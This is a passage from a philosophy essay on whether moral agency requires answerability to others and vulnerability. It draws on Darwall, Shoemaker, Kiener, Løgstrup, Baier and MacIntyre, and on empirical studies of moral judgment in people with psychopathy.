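Brandom thinks we treat many claims as acceptable until someone challenges them, and that a challenge may itself need support. If Ruth replied, "How do I know you even have a brother?", Daniel could fairly ask why she doubted it.

Brandom uses this picture to explain what it means to understand a claim. A parrot might learn to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red, and be as reliable as any human observer. But it does not know that red things are coloured, or that something red all over isn't green, so it commits itself to nothing. For Brandom, a claim gets its meaning from what counts as a reason for it and what it is a reason for, and speakers keep track of this by holding one another to what they say.

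Moral agents act for reasons that they understand. If Brandom is right that nobody can understand reasons without belonging to a practice of asking for them, then nobody can be a moral agent without belonging to one. His premise is controversial, because babies and apes seem to solve problems without being able to defend a claim. Brandom would say that they respond to the world intelligently without grasping concepts, but others think that concepts come first and that the practice of asking for reasons depends on them.

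Even if we accept the premise, taking part in this practice does not make anyone a moral agent. Two geologists can challenge each other's claims about the age of a rock without raising a moral question. Someone might defend his geology well but fail to understand any moral complaint. To answer for how he has treated other people, he must also understand why they would object.

### One kind of responsibility or three

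Philosophers who agree that responsible people can be asked to explain themselves disagree about how much of responsibility this covers. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that our practices contain three separate conceptions of responsibility, and that Scanlon had conflated two of them and neglected the third.

Shoemaker's attributability concerns character, much like Watson's, and his answerability concerns judgments about what is worth doing. Someone is accountable for an act, in his sense, if others can hold it against that person as a failure to regard them properly. Each kind of responsibility depends on a different capacity, and someone could have one capacity but lack another. Shoemaker uses this to argue that people with psychopathy may be responsible in some ways but not in others.

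His case for separating attributability from answerability relies on attitudes that do not follow our judgments. Suppose Ruth's son has robbed her repeatedly and shows no remorse. She thinks he has done nothing to deserve her love and she would be better off without him, but she loves him anyway. If a friend asks why, she has no reasons to give. Her love still reveals a great deal about her, so it seems we can attribute it to her even though she cannot answer for it.

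Angela Smith (2012), in a reply also called *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, defends a single notion of responsibility. She holds that being responsible for something means being open, in principle, to a demand to justify it. Ruth's friend can sensibly ask what she still sees in her son, even if she answers poorly or not at all, whereas it would make no sense to ask her to justify her height. On this view, accountability isn't a separate kind of responsibility either, because how others may fairly respond to someone is a further question, beyond whether that person is responsible.

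Smith's theory covers more than deliberate choices. In an earlier article, *Responsibility for Attitudes* (2005), she discussed forgetting a close friend's birthday. Nobody decides to forget, but we tend to remember what matters to us, so the friend may reasonably wonder how much the friendship matters. Ruth could ask Daniel the same question, and saying that he never chose to forget would be a poor defence.

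But forgetting does not always reveal what someone cares about. Parents have left babies in hot cars, with fatal results, because a change in routine led them to believe they had already dropped the child off. It would be cruel and usually false to conclude that they didn't care about the child. If a person is answerable only for what reflects her judgments, it is hard to explain why such a parent should have to answer for what happened, yet it would be very strange if nobody could ask her about it.

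This suggests that Shoemaker and Smith both tie answers too closely to what an act reveals about the agent's judgment. Smith has the stronger argument about Ruth's love, though, because it can make sense to ask someone a question even if she is unable to answer it.

### Owing an answer without being to blame

Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, give an example of someone who is answerable without having a reason to offer. If I hit you without thinking, I will recognise your right to ask why, even if I have no idea myself. "I don't know, I'm so sorry" would be a kind of answer, and a better one than an invented reason. People often invent reasons without realising it, which is a problem for any theory that requires an accurate explanation.

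In another of their examples, a man borrows a friend's car. He parks it safely and then sees a passing car scrape the side. When his friend notices the damage, she reasonably assumes he did it. He owes her an explanation, although he did nothing wrong and did not cause the damage. Once she has heard it, she has no reason to be indignant with him, but he still ought to help her give the police a detailed report.

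It may be more accurate to say that the borrower is answering for how he looked after the car than for what the other driver did to it. He looked after it well, so either way he has to answer without being at fault. He owes the owner an answer because she trusted him with the car. A passer-by who saw the collision might do well to leave a note, but she could not demand one from him in the same way.

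Vallor and Vierkant take their broad idea of an answer from the legal philosopher Antony Duff, who pointed out that people can ask for many things besides reasons. Someone who has suffered harm may want an apology, a remedy or a change in behaviour rather than an explanation. In *Answering for Crime* (2007), Duff also separated responsibility from liability. A defendant who admits killing someone has to answer for it in court, but she is not liable to punishment if she shows that she acted in self-defence. Her defence makes sense only because she had something to answer for. Duff thinks that people who call others to account also have duties, including a duty to listen to the reply.

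Maximilian Kiener extends Duff's approach to cases of sheer bad luck. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), he borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over and kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver was paying attention, his brakes worked, and nobody could have stopped in time. Kiener holds that the driver is still "strictly" answerable, meaning answerable without fault. In his view, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind, as every driver does. The child's parents can demand that the driver acknowledge his part in the death, tell them what happened and assure them that he took care. Unlike someone who is strictly liable in law, the driver can escape blame by showing that he took care.

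Shoemaker disagrees. The driver saw no reason to hit the child, and looking back, he finds nothing in his decisions that he should change. The death therefore reflects no judgment of his, and he is not answerable for it in Shoemaker's sense.

Kiener starts from Gardner's observation that a reason does not disappear when we fail to act on it. We should still do the next best thing. A father who promised his children a day at the beach and then had to cancel should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise, even if he was right to cancel. Kiener argues that the next best thing for the lorry driver includes answering the parents.

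The comparison is imperfect because the father had a reason to go to the beach and did not go, whereas the driver did everything he had reason to do. Kiener replies that the driver's precautions were meant to prevent such a death and failed, but this is a rather different kind of failure. Kiener is more persuasive when he argues that the driver must not tell the parents that it was bad luck and nothing to do with him, because that would be treating them with contempt.

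The driver owes the parents an answer as well as compassion, though a critic could say this case shows only that he owes the compassion anyone at the scene would. If he had a passenger, she would also be callous to shrug the death off, and the parents might ask her what she saw. But they could ask only the driver to assure them that he had been driving carefully, and he couldn't send someone else to answer for him.

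Kiener's *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) also responds to the objection that answerability without fault is a contradiction in terms. The objection works only if answering means defending a judgment that the act revealed, which would leave the driver with nothing to defend. If answering includes acknowledging what one did and explaining how it happened, there is no contradiction. The dispute is partly about how to use a word, but Kiener also thinks that what the driver owes is a form of moral responsibility, and Shoemaker does not. In a later book, Kiener (2025) adds that people can sometimes make themselves responsible by taking responsibility, much as they can obligate themselves by making a promise.

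### Alone on an island

If moral agency involves owing other people answers, can someone with no other people around be a moral agent? The shipwrecked Daniel is an easy case, since he could still answer if someone turned up. Someone who had lived alone on the island since birth and had never had to explain herself to anyone would be much harder to classify.

Korsgaard thinks that such a person could still have obligations. Human beings are aware of what tempts them to act, and can ask whether it is a good reason. When the islander is tempted to eat the last of her seeds and decides that she shouldn't, she gives herself an order and must answer to herself if she disobeys it. Korsgaard says she has a "second person within".

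Darwall doubts that she would discover this ability by herself. He imagines someone who sees that certain outcomes would be good and acts to bring them about. This person can reason well and correct his mistakes, but he is following the value he sees in the world, much as he follows evidence in forming a belief. Darwall thinks we have to deal with others who make claims on us to learn that we can bind ourselves. Korsgaard replies that even this reasoner has to decide whether to treat what he sees as a reason, so he is already relying on his own authority.

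Korsgaard is more convincing about whether the islander could have the ability, though Darwall may still be right about how people come to notice it. But Korsgaard concedes that reflection by itself would show the islander only that she owed it *to herself* to treat another person well. The idea of owing it to the other person requires the kind of relationship Darwall describes. If a sailor washed ashore and she took his water, she might be ashamed of falling below her own standards without understanding his complaint.

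### Victims who cannot ask

Many victims cannot demand an explanation. Babies and animals cannot put a complaint into words, the dead cannot complain, and the people who will live with our pollution have not been born. If an act wronged only victims who could demand an explanation, murdering someone would not wrong them, though assaulting them could.

Under Darwall's theory, people other than the person wronged can make the demand. The stranger must keep off your foot even when you are asleep, because any member of the moral community has the authority to object. Kiener's lorry driver answers to the child's parents. Scanlon considered a similar idea, imagining trustees who would reject principles on behalf of creatures that cannot assess them.

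Appealing to a representative explains who may ask for an explanation, but there may be nobody left to ask. Suppose that the last person on earth amuses himself by tormenting the last cat. He is surely doing wrong, yet nobody will ever call him to account. Darwall can say that we are also accountable to ourselves, and that the man should demand better of himself as a member of a community that has died out. Or he can appeal to the demands others would have the authority to make. Both replies seem reasonable, but they make the condition much weaker, because it now requires only that the man be the kind of being to whom a demand could be addressed, whether or not anyone makes one.

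The same problem arises when the victim is awake but nobody has yet said anything. *Rights and the second-person standpoint* argues that two of Darwall's main claims fit badly together. He holds that a demand gives people a reason they would not otherwise have had, and also that every moral obligation is second-personal in this way. Taken literally, this might suggest that the stranger does no wrong until you tell him to move. Darwall can reply that we all constantly demand of one another that we not tread on people, so nobody has to say it aloud. But then "Get off my foot" reminds the stranger of a reason he already had. A demand more clearly creates a new reason when a sergeant gives an order, or when someone asks for the return of a book that her friend could otherwise have kept for another month.

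Asking for an explanation may also be dangerous for a victim. Enslaved people could seldom demand explanations from their owners without risking a beating, but their owners still owed them answers. If people were answerable only when someone dared to question them, the most powerful would have the least to answer for. Darwall distinguishes having authority from having other people recognise it, and enslaved people had the authority to demand explanations even when their owners didn't recognise it.

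### The charge of circularity

A demand binds only someone competent to respond to it, which means she can see that it is justified and hold herself to it. But someone who can do that seems to be a moral agent already, in which case being asked to explain herself cannot be what makes her one. Korsgaard raises a version of this worry when she remarks that it would be natural to think the capacity to obligate oneself comes first.

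Darwall openly defines his main ideas in terms of one another, and he thinks we cannot explain any of them without the others. One person has authority over another if the other is responsible to her for complying with her valid demands, and a demand is valid if it is within the authority of the person who makes it. This need not be a defect, since we cannot explain what a buyer is without mentioning sellers, and both exist. But learning that buyers are those to whom sellers sell would not help us tell whether a particular creature could buy things. We would have to find out whether it understood money and exchange.

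We also cannot settle the matter by looking at whom people actually question. Fischer and Ravizza's objection to Strawson applies here, and Shoemaker (2017) illustrates it with a society that wrongly fails to hold women responsible.

A more promising reply is that people can become competent by being asked to explain themselves. Vallor and Vierkant, drawing on Vargas and McGeer, compare responsible agency to skill at mountain biking, which people have to keep up, rather than to a fixed trait such as lactose intolerance. Long before a four-year-old can give a proper answer, his parents ask him why he hit his sister. They treat him as slightly more responsible than he is, and he gradually learns what counts as a reason and what his sister might say to it.

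This avoids the circularity because the ability develops over time, and answering each question takes only the ability that earlier questions helped to produce. The child must still have some ability at the start, since no amount of questioning would teach the cat to answer. This account also supports only the developmental claim, because Ruth can ask Daniel about the empty bowl without knowing how he learned to answer.

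## Vulnerability and dependence

Children learn to explain themselves from adults who feed them, protect them and could easily hurt them. Several philosophers think morality begins with the fact that people can suffer harm and need one another's help. But they use "vulnerability" to argue for three quite different theses.

There are three theses about vulnerability here. The first is about where our duties come from. According to it, Daniel has to feed the cat because it will go hungry if he doesn't. The second, about what a moral agent can understand, is that Daniel can see what is bad about hunger only because he can go hungry himself. The third, about accountability, is that Ruth can call Daniel to account only because her reaction can affect him.

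The thesis about duties does not imply that Daniel is vulnerable, because a neighbour whom nothing could hurt would still have a hungry cat to feed. So anyone who wants to show that moral agents must be vulnerable has to argue for one of the other two theses.

### Power over other people

The Danish philosopher and theologian K. E. Løgstrup began *The Ethical Demand* (1956) with trust, which he thought people show one another constantly. If we expected everyone we met to lie and steal, he wrote, our lives would wither. Stern (2020), in *Vulnerability, Trust, and Overdemandingness*, suggests that Løgstrup was thinking of Denmark under German occupation.

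To trust someone is to put part of one's life in their hands. Stern's example is a traveller who asks a stranger the way to the station. By asking, she gives him an influence over her route that he did not have before, and he could send her the wrong way and take the last seat on the train himself. Løgstrup thought it unfair that one independent person should have such direct power over another. This power gives rise to what he called the ethical demand, which is to use it for the other person's good.

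Nobody has to put the demand into words. In the parable of the Good Samaritan, the man lying injured by the road asks for nothing, but his life depends on the Samaritan. An enemy who distrusts us may depend on us too. Because the demand is to do what is good for people, it may differ from what they ask for.

Løgstrup denied that our responsibility is limitless, even though almost everyone could use our help. He warned that some people exaggerate their responsibilities to give their own lives meaning, and that others take over decisions they should leave alone, as overzealous parents do. Stern finds a further limit in the idea of power. If the stranger doesn't know where the station is, he has no power over the traveller's route and no duty to direct her. This limit also explains why Daniel, who had the key, had to feed the cat and the rest of the street did not.

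Dependence alone cannot create a duty. A slave owner who never learned to cook may depend entirely on the people he enslaves, but they do him no wrong if they run away and leave him hungry. To explain why, we have to say that he was never entitled to their work.

We can also wrong people without harming them. Suppose Daniel napped in Ruth's bed while she was away and washed the sheets, and she never found out. Løgstrup could say that Ruth was vulnerable to Daniel because he had her key, and that he used this power for himself. That seems right, but then the wrong is the misuse of power, whether or not it does any harm.

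### The face of the other

Emmanuel Levinas, a French philosopher born in Lithuania, spent most of the Second World War as a German prisoner, and his Lithuanian family did not survive it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emmanuel Levinas*, he wanted ethics to be "first philosophy", a place philosophers had usually given to metaphysics or theology. He was describing what it is like to meet another person, before we have had time to think about it, rather than proposing a rule for telling right from wrong. An older version of that entry describes the other person's gaze as both a command and a plea, meaning "do not kill me".

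Levinas used the term "the face" for what confronts us in this way. A murderer may be physically able to kill the person in front of him, who may have no means of resisting. Levinas thought this defencelessness was itself an ethical kind of resistance.

He also denied that the relation is symmetrical. In an interview that My Jewish Learning's *Responsibility in the Face of the Other* reproduces, he said that the other person's right to exist comes before his own, and agreed that he owes more to the other than to himself. The other person may have duties to him too, but he did not think his own depended on them.

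Once a third person is involved, we have to compare people's claims, and Levinas thought that this was when justice became necessary. A more serious difficulty is that we often harm people we never meet. An official who orders a valley flooded may never see the people who live there, but he has duties to all of them. Levinas may be right about how we first come to feel responsible, but we can be responsible to people without meeting them.

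### The work of care

Care ethics begins with relationships that may last for years. It grew out of work in the 1980s by the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings. A review of *Beyond the Ethical Demand* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that Løgstrup has much in common with them.

Eva Feder Kittay's *Love's Labor* (1999) draws on her life with her daughter Sesha, who has severe cognitive disabilities and needs help with almost everything. Kittay argues that theories of justice go wrong when they treat society as an arrangement among independent adults, because this leaves out people like Sesha and those who look after them. Someone who cares for a dependent person all day has little time to earn a living, so she comes to depend on a partner, an employer or the state. Kittay's model for what society owes caregivers is the doula, who looks after a new mother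 so that the mother can look after her baby.

Virginia Held, in *The Ethics of Care* (2006), treats care both as a kind of work and as a standard for judging relationships. A marriage in which the wife does all the caring may be bad by that standard, and Held does not think we should preserve every relationship. She also leaves room for justice, but thinks it belongs within a wider network of caring relationships.

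Kittay and Held make a strong case that other people's needs give us duties. They do not claim that a carer must be vulnerable to count as a moral agent. But a good carer notices needs that nobody has mentioned, which may be easier for someone who has had such needs herself.

### Dependent reasoners

Alasdair MacIntyre opens *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) by complaining that moral philosophers since Plato have rarely mentioned illness, injury or disability. When they do, he wrote, they treat the people affected as possible objects of benevolence, and present the moral agents who might help them as "continuously rational, healthy, and untroubled" (quoted in Patheos' *MacIntyre's Revelatory Argument About Disability*).

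*Natural Rights and Human Vulnerability* (2002) takes up this complaint by asking what philosophers could offer Afghan widows who worked in bakeries until the Taliban government ordered women out of the workforce. Their situation also shows that people can make one another vulnerable. The women were able to support their children by baking, but they faced starvation because the government barred them from working.

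MacIntyre had earlier tried to explain morality through social practices. First Things' *Still Waiting for Benedict* quotes his later admission that he had been wrong to think ethics could be independent of biology. Humanum Review's *i am my animal body* describes his comparison of human beings with dolphins, fellow animals that also fall ill, get injured and cannot flourish without help from others of their kind.

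MacIntyre argues that people depend on others to learn how to reason about what to do. A baby simply wants milk. To become what he calls an independent practical reasoner, it must learn to stand back from its desires, ask whether it has good reason to act on them, and imagine different futures. Adults have to look after it for years and teach it reasons for doing something other than what it wants, without knowing whether they will get anything in return. Adults still need friends to point out mistakes they cannot see, and most will be ill or frail again.

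MacIntyre concludes that people need two sets of virtues. In a passage that For Work / Against Work reproduces, he says one set enables us to be independent and accountable reasoners, and the other enables us to acknowledge how much we depend on others. Aristotle's great-souled man lacks the second set. He likes to give help but is ashamed to receive it, and he remembers what he did for others better than what they did for him.

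MacIntyre shows that human beings become moral agents through dependence, and that they misjudge their own lives if they forget this. The stronger thesis, that only a being that can suffer harm can understand harm, needs a further argument about understanding. To understand why humiliation is bad, we have to know that people try to avoid it and also grasp why it matters to them. We seem to grasp this by recalling times when something mattered to us. A being for whom nothing could ever go badly would have no such memories.

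This is partly right. Daniel could follow a feeding schedule without any idea what hunger is like. But if the cat got shut in a cupboard, he would have to see for himself that this was bad for it, because Ruth's instructions wouldn't cover that.

However, people can understand harms they could never suffer. A male midwife cannot go through labour, but he can learn a great deal about it by listening to women and watching them give birth. A defender of the thesis can reply that he has at least felt some pain, such as that of a broken arm. But if he can learn about the pain of childbirth mainly by listening and watching, it is hard to prove that a being that feels no pain could not learn the same things.

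### What people cannot say about themselves

Judith Butler's *Giving an Account of Oneself* (2005) argues that dependence also limits how well people can explain themselves. Other people cared for us, spoke to us and frightened us before we could form memories. We did not choose the language and norms we use to describe ourselves. When we tell our life story, we shape it partly for the listener. So nobody can give a complete account of how they became the person who acted.

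Like Levinas, Butler traces responsibility to the way others address us, so we can be responsible without being able to explain ourselves fully. Butler thinks we should be humble about the accounts we give of ourselves and patient with other people's, and that insisting that someone make perfect sense of themselves can be a kind of violence.

This matters less for some questions than others. When Ruth asked why the bowl was empty, Daniel could explain without discussing his infancy. If she asked why he is the sort of person who forgets a promise when his brother turns up, he might only be able to guess. But he can apologise or set an alarm without knowing the answer.

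### Trusting and being trusted

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier thought it strange that moral philosophers had said so little about trust. She suggested that they had concentrated on contracts, which suit adults of roughly equal power. A baby cannot make a contract, but it has to accept food from people who could do anything they liked to it.

Baier distinguished trusting people from relying on them. Kant's neighbours, for example, used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in, they might have been annoyed, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his habits and not on his goodwill. She first defined trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". In *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, Baier (1997) explained that she did not mean a deliberate act of acceptance. People can trust someone without ever having imagined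 a betrayal.

When we trust people, we usually leave some decisions to them. Ruth, for example, did not tell Daniel what to do if the cat refused its food. This discretion has limits, and Baier imagines a well-meaning babysitter who oversteps them by painting the nursery purple. Discretion also makes it easier to hide misconduct, since a dishonest plumber can always say he used his judgment.

A person who trusts is vulnerable, and the person she trusts usually is too. Baier thought that even babies and their parents are vulnerable to each other, though very unequally, because a child can hurt its parents and its power over them grows every year. She contrasted this with trust in God, whom no believer can injure. ELCA's *The Moral Weight of Trust* quotes her remark that an all-knowing and all-powerful God could not trust anyone, because trust requires limited knowledge and control.

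Baier did not think that fear makes anyone trustworthy. Her view counts against the idea that, because trust normally makes both sides vulnerable, we can hold people to account only when we can hurt them back. In her lectures on *Trust* (1991), she gives the example of a wife who controls the money and has reliable spies. The wife can count on her husband's fidelity, but she is relying on a threat. If we learned that people had done what we trusted them to do only because they feared being found out, we would have good reason to stop trusting them.

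Baier also discusses a John Updike story in which a father persuades his three-year-old son, Harold, to jump into a swimming pool and then fails to catch him. Harold's mother slaps the father. Harold grows up trusting his father and distrusting his mother, although she was the one he could count on to punish anyone who endangered him. Baier does not find this surprising, because the father meant well but misjudged what he could do, while the mother's anger seemed to Harold to be aimed at him too.

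However, she did not recommend forgiving everything. If one customer never complains about worsening service, her neighbours may soon get worse service too. Complaining in such cases shows people what others expect of them and helps keep them trustworthy.

### Blame as training

McGeer and Vargas have developed this thought into a theory of blame called the agency-cultivation view. As Vallor and Vierkant describe it, blame serves a future purpose even when the person blaming is thinking only about the past. It makes people more aware of their failings and more sensitive to what is at stake for others.

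McGeer argues that adults still need this help because moral norms change. People keep renegotiating what counts as a cruel joke or a fair share of the housework. A man who learned the rules at twenty and then ignored everyone's reactions for forty years would know a set of rules that few people still followed.

McGeer and Vargas differ from Schlick, who thought people are responsible wherever reward and punishment would work, because they want blame to produce better moral agents and not just better behaviour. Ruth could get Daniel to feed the cat by paying him, but that would not help him understand why he should have fed it. In *Building Better Beings* (2013), Vargas also uses the good effects of blame to justify the practice as a whole rather than each occasion of it, so he can say that it is wrong to blame an innocent man even when doing so would be useful.

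The same answer applies to people who have no time left to improve. Suppose a dying man confesses that he stole from Ruth's mother for years. Blaming him will not train him for anything, but Vargas can say that blaming him is part of a practice that benefits everyone else. This is a reasonable defence of the practice, but it leaves out Ruth's own reason for blaming him, which is what he did to her mother. She would have that reason even if the practice did no good.

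It is also unclear how much vulnerability the training requires. Daniel could learn something from seeing the empty bowl and the sick cat, even if Ruth said nothing. Vallor and Vierkant would reply that information is not enough, because feelings such as shame and remorse provide the motive to change. That is probably true of most people, but someone who already wanted to do the right thing would only need to learn where he had gone wrong. So the view gives good reason to think that moral agents with limited knowledge need feedback, but not that the feedback has to be painful.

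### Relationship without injury

So far, vulnerability has meant that something can go wrong for someone. Two other approaches make relationships basic to morality without starting there.

Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher who works in South Africa, has built a moral theory from ideas associated with *ubuntu*, a southern African word for humanness. According to a well-known saying, a person is a person through other persons. In a 2007 article, Metz proposed that an act is right insofar as it produces harmony and reduces discord. People live in harmony when they think of themselves as "we", take part in shared projects, and help one another for one another's sake. His book *A Relational Moral Theory* (2022) puts more emphasis on respecting each individual's capacity for such relationships, which makes it harder to justify sacrificing one person to create more harmony among the rest.

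Suppose Daniel never harmed Ruth but also never returned a greeting, accepted an invitation or took any interest in the street. Metz can explain why something would be morally missing from Daniel's life, which is harder to do with a theory that starts from injury. One worry is that an ethics of harmony will favour conformity. Metz can reply that harmony in his sense requires people to share a way of life willingly and care about one another's good, which rules out forcing them to conform.

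Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont interpret Confucian ethics as an ethics of roles. On their reading, a person is the sum of the roles he lives, rather than an individual who happens to have relationships. Daniel is a brother, a son and a neighbour, and he is good if he lives these roles well. In the *Analects*, the governor of She praises a man so upright that he testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that among his people fathers and sons cover for one another, and that doing so is upright.

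The owner of the sheep might disagree. Roles can also be unjust in themselves, as when a society expects wives to obey their husbands in everything. Confucians can answer that roles include a duty to object. In the *Classic of Family Reverence*, Confucius says that a son who simply obeys his father's wrongful orders does not show real reverence. But to know which orders are wrongful, the son needs a standard beyond what his father expects of him.

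Neither approach clearly requires moral agents to be vulnerable. For Metz, a moral agent must be able to identify with others and act for their good. A being that nobody could hurt might do both, though nobody could help it in return. Such a being would fit less easily into role ethics, because people learn their roles in families, and it is hard to see how a being with no needs could be anyone's child.

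### An invulnerable god

If moral agents had to be vulnerable, an invulnerable god could not be a moral agent. Many theologians have held that God knows everything and cannot suffer. Such a god would understand what hunger does to us, which contradicts the thesis that only a being that can suffer harm can understand harm.

Defenders of the thesis can reply that the example assumes what they deny. If nobody can fully understand suffering without being able to suffer, then a god that cannot suffer does not know everything. Some believers seem to have felt the same difficulty. The Letter to the Hebrews presents Christ as a high priest who can sympathise with human weakness because he has faced the same trials. So the example does not refute the thesis, but its defenders still have to say what the god would fail to understand, and how this would stop it from knowing that it had wronged someone.

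The story of Sodom in Genesis counts against the thesis that only a being exposed to others' reactions is accountable. When God is considering whether to destroy the city, Abraham asks whether the judge of all the earth will not do what is just. Abraham has no power over God and calls himself dust and ashes. But his question makes sense, and he would have had a legitimate complaint if God had killed the innocent along with the guilty. Defenders of the thesis could reply that God listens to Abraham, and agrees to spare the city for the sake of fifty righteous people, and eventually for ten. But this shows only that God can be moved by reasons, which is a much weaker condition than being vulnerable to injury.

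The thesis that our duties come from other people's vulnerability can account for a god's duties to us. A god would have more power over us than anyone else has, so Løgstrup's demand would apply to it in full. It is harder to say whether we could wrong the god. Baier mentions versions of God who can be insulted but not injured. If insulting such a god would be wrong, the reason cannot be that the insult injures it. Defenders of the thesis could count the insult as a harm, but if they count every wrong as a harm, the thesis becomes true by definition.

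### A ruler no one can punish

Thomas Hobbes held that subjects could never justly punish their sovereign, and that a sovereign might act wickedly but could not do them an injustice. His reason was that they had authorised everything the sovereign did, not that they were too weak to resist.

The tyrant Zhou's own subjects overthrew him. When a king asked Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BC, whether it was acceptable to kill one's ruler, Mencius answered that he had heard of the punishment of a mere fellow called Zhou, but not of the killing of a ruler. In his view, Zhou had failed so badly in his role that he no longer counted as a ruler.

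If the revolt had failed, the tyrant's victims would have had just as good a complaint against him. This counts against the thesis about accountability if "exposed to others' reactions" means that others can punish the agent, because on that reading a tyrant could stop being accountable by hiring more guards.

Defenders might reply that even a tyrant can mind when people hate him or laugh at him. But he might not mind, and his victims' complaint does not depend on whether he does. A better reply is that he is accountable because people would be entitled to punish him, whether or not they can. This fits what we usually mean by accountability, but he no longer has to be vulnerable to be accountable.

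Someone also has to carry out punishment. *Baier's Hume* sets out her point that letting people enforce obligations means trusting them with great power over others. Unless the enforcers can punish one another, there will be someone whom no one can punish and everyone else has to trust.

The agency-cultivation view is stronger. If courtiers praise everything a ruler does, he loses feedback that might have corrected him, and his judgment will probably get worse. That risk is a good reason not to give anyone such power, but it concerns how rulers become bad, and a ruler who has become bad is still doing wrong.

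### A person indifferent to blame

Someone who is indifferent to blame may still be easy to punish. The question is whether other people's reactions have to matter to him for him to be a moral agent. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus advised his students that if they heard someone had spoken ill of them, they should answer that the critic must not have known about their other faults, or he would have mentioned those too.

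A person who really felt this way could listen to Ruth's complaint, agree with it and pay the vet without being upset. It would be absurd to say that Ruth could not hold him to account, since he had done everything she asked. This counts against the thesis about accountability if exposure to others' reactions means being hurt by them. Its defenders can say that the Stoic is still open to what Ruth says, even though it does not upset him.

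Suppose a man understands her complaint and agrees with it, but does nothing because he doesn't care. Vallor and Vierkant hold that we are justified in holding people responsible as long as they can improve. If this man could learn to care, even over many years, there may be a point in blaming him. If he could not, the agency-cultivation view seems to excuse him, and others might escape blame by making themselves equally callous.

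Vargas could reply that people who made themselves callous are responsible for having done so, and that a practice of excusing them would encourage callousness. That reply is convincing about such people, but it does not apply to someone who never had the capacity to care.

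## What studies of people show about the three conditions

Psychologists looking for people who lack the capacity to care have studied offenders with psychopathy, a personality disorder whose signs include shallow feelings, a lack of remorse and a readiness to manipulate others. Psychopathy comes in degrees, and people who score high on the standard checklist still care about some of what others think of them. Many have a grand opinion of themselves and like an audience. But they come closer than most people to the man who understands Ruth's complaint and isn't moved by it.

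### What people with psychopathy know

Much of the research uses a task that psychologists first designed for children. As Neil Levy explains in *Psychopaths and blame* (2014), children as young as three accept that talking in class is all right if the teacher allows it, but deny that a teacher could make it all right to pull someone's hair. They are distinguishing moral rules from conventional ones, which depend on somebody's authority.

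James Blair (1995) gave the task to twenty patients in English high-security hospitals, ten of whom had high psychopathy scores. He told them stories about children who hurt someone or broke a classroom rule, and asked whether each act was wrong, how serious it was, why it was wrong, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher had permitted it. The patients with low scores drew the usual distinction, but most of those with high scores did not. They were also less likely to mention the victim's pain when they explained why an act was wrong.

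Blair had expected people who felt little for victims to treat hitting as just another broken rule. Instead, they mistakenly treated talking in class like hitting, and denied that anyone could make it acceptable. Blair suggested that they wanted to convince the staff they had reformed, in which case the task partly measured how much they hoped to be released.

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) tried to remove this incentive. They gave 109 prisoners a list of acts, told them that other people considered half of the acts wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked them to identify that half. This meant a prisoner could no longer impress anyone by condemning everything. Prisoners with high total psychopathy scores did about as well as those with low scores, although intelligence and some components of psychopathy were related to performance.

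A prisoner could pass this version just by knowing what other people think. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an experiment that separated people's own standards from their beliefs about society's by asking some American volunteers whether they found an action acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that psychopathic traits are associated with differences in both.

People may also share others' moral judgments but make different choices. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students considered ten moral dilemmas and said both whether an act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits, especially emotional ones, were more likely to say that they would harm someone for the greater good, but no more likely to call it acceptable. The students were only imagining what they would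 do, and research on offenders is less clear. *Rational, emotional, or both?* found no meaningful link between offenders' total psychopathy scores and their moral decisions, because different components of psychopathy were associated with different decisions.

This evidence makes it hard to argue that people who feel little for others cannot know what is wrong. But it does not refute the constitutive claim, because a defender can say that these prisoners know only which acts people *call* wrong. No sorting task could rule this out, since someone who knew only what people say would sort the acts the same way.

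### Whether they are fully responsible

Levy is willing to grant that people with psychopathy know what morality requires, but he argues that they still deserve less than full blame, because what an act expresses depends on what the agent understood about it. If a tourist makes a gesture that he knows is forbidden, without any idea how degrading it is, he is being rude, but he has not insulted his hosts as gravely as a local would have. In the same way, Levy thinks that someone who learned the rule against cruelty without appreciating what it is like to be hurt cannot show his victims as much contempt as other cruel people do.

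Matthew Talbert has defended blaming people with psychopathy. In his view, a man who knows he is hurting someone and doesn't see that as a reason to stop shows contempt, and the victim can resent it even if the man was never able to see things differently.

Levy's argument works best if the offender is like the tourist, who would learn something if his hosts explained the gesture. A con man who looks for recent widows is different, because he relies on knowing what grief does to people. Levy could say that the con man can predict distress without appreciating why it matters. But it would then matter whether he is unable to appreciate this or never tries.

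Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) found some evidence that such people can try. They scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other men during films of hands caressing or hitting each other. When the offenders simply watched, the brain areas involved in having such experiences themselves responded less than in the other men. When the researchers asked them to feel what the people in the films were feeling, most of the difference disappeared. Brain activity is an indirect measure of feeling, and feeling something on request for a few minutes is much less than caring about someone. Still, if some of these men can respond to others and usually don't, the case for exempting them is weaker, and blaming them might serve a purpose under the practical claim.

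Jeanette Kennett (2002) compared psychopathy with autism. Some autistic people find it hard to tell what others are feeling but take great care to treat them properly, often by working out explicitly what they ought to do. Kennett concluded, much as Kant would have, that a moral agent needs empathy less than a concern to act on good reasons. The comparison shows that someone can be a conscientious moral agent even if they find it hard to read others' feelings. But autistic people often mind very much when they learn that they have hurt someone, so they are poor examples of people with no stake in others' feelings.

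A few people are born unable to feel pain, so studying them can test the thesis that only a being that can suffer a harm can understand it. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues (2006) studied twelve such people. The twelve judged other people's pain from their faces about as well as anyone else did, but they tended to underestimate pain when they watched films of injuries that didn't show the victim's reaction. It seems that never having felt pain makes it harder to imagine, but that other people's reactions can largely make up for this. However, all twelve had presumably been frightened or sad at some time, so the study doesn't show what someone would understand if nothing had ever gone badly for them.

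### Guilt, apology and reasons in small children

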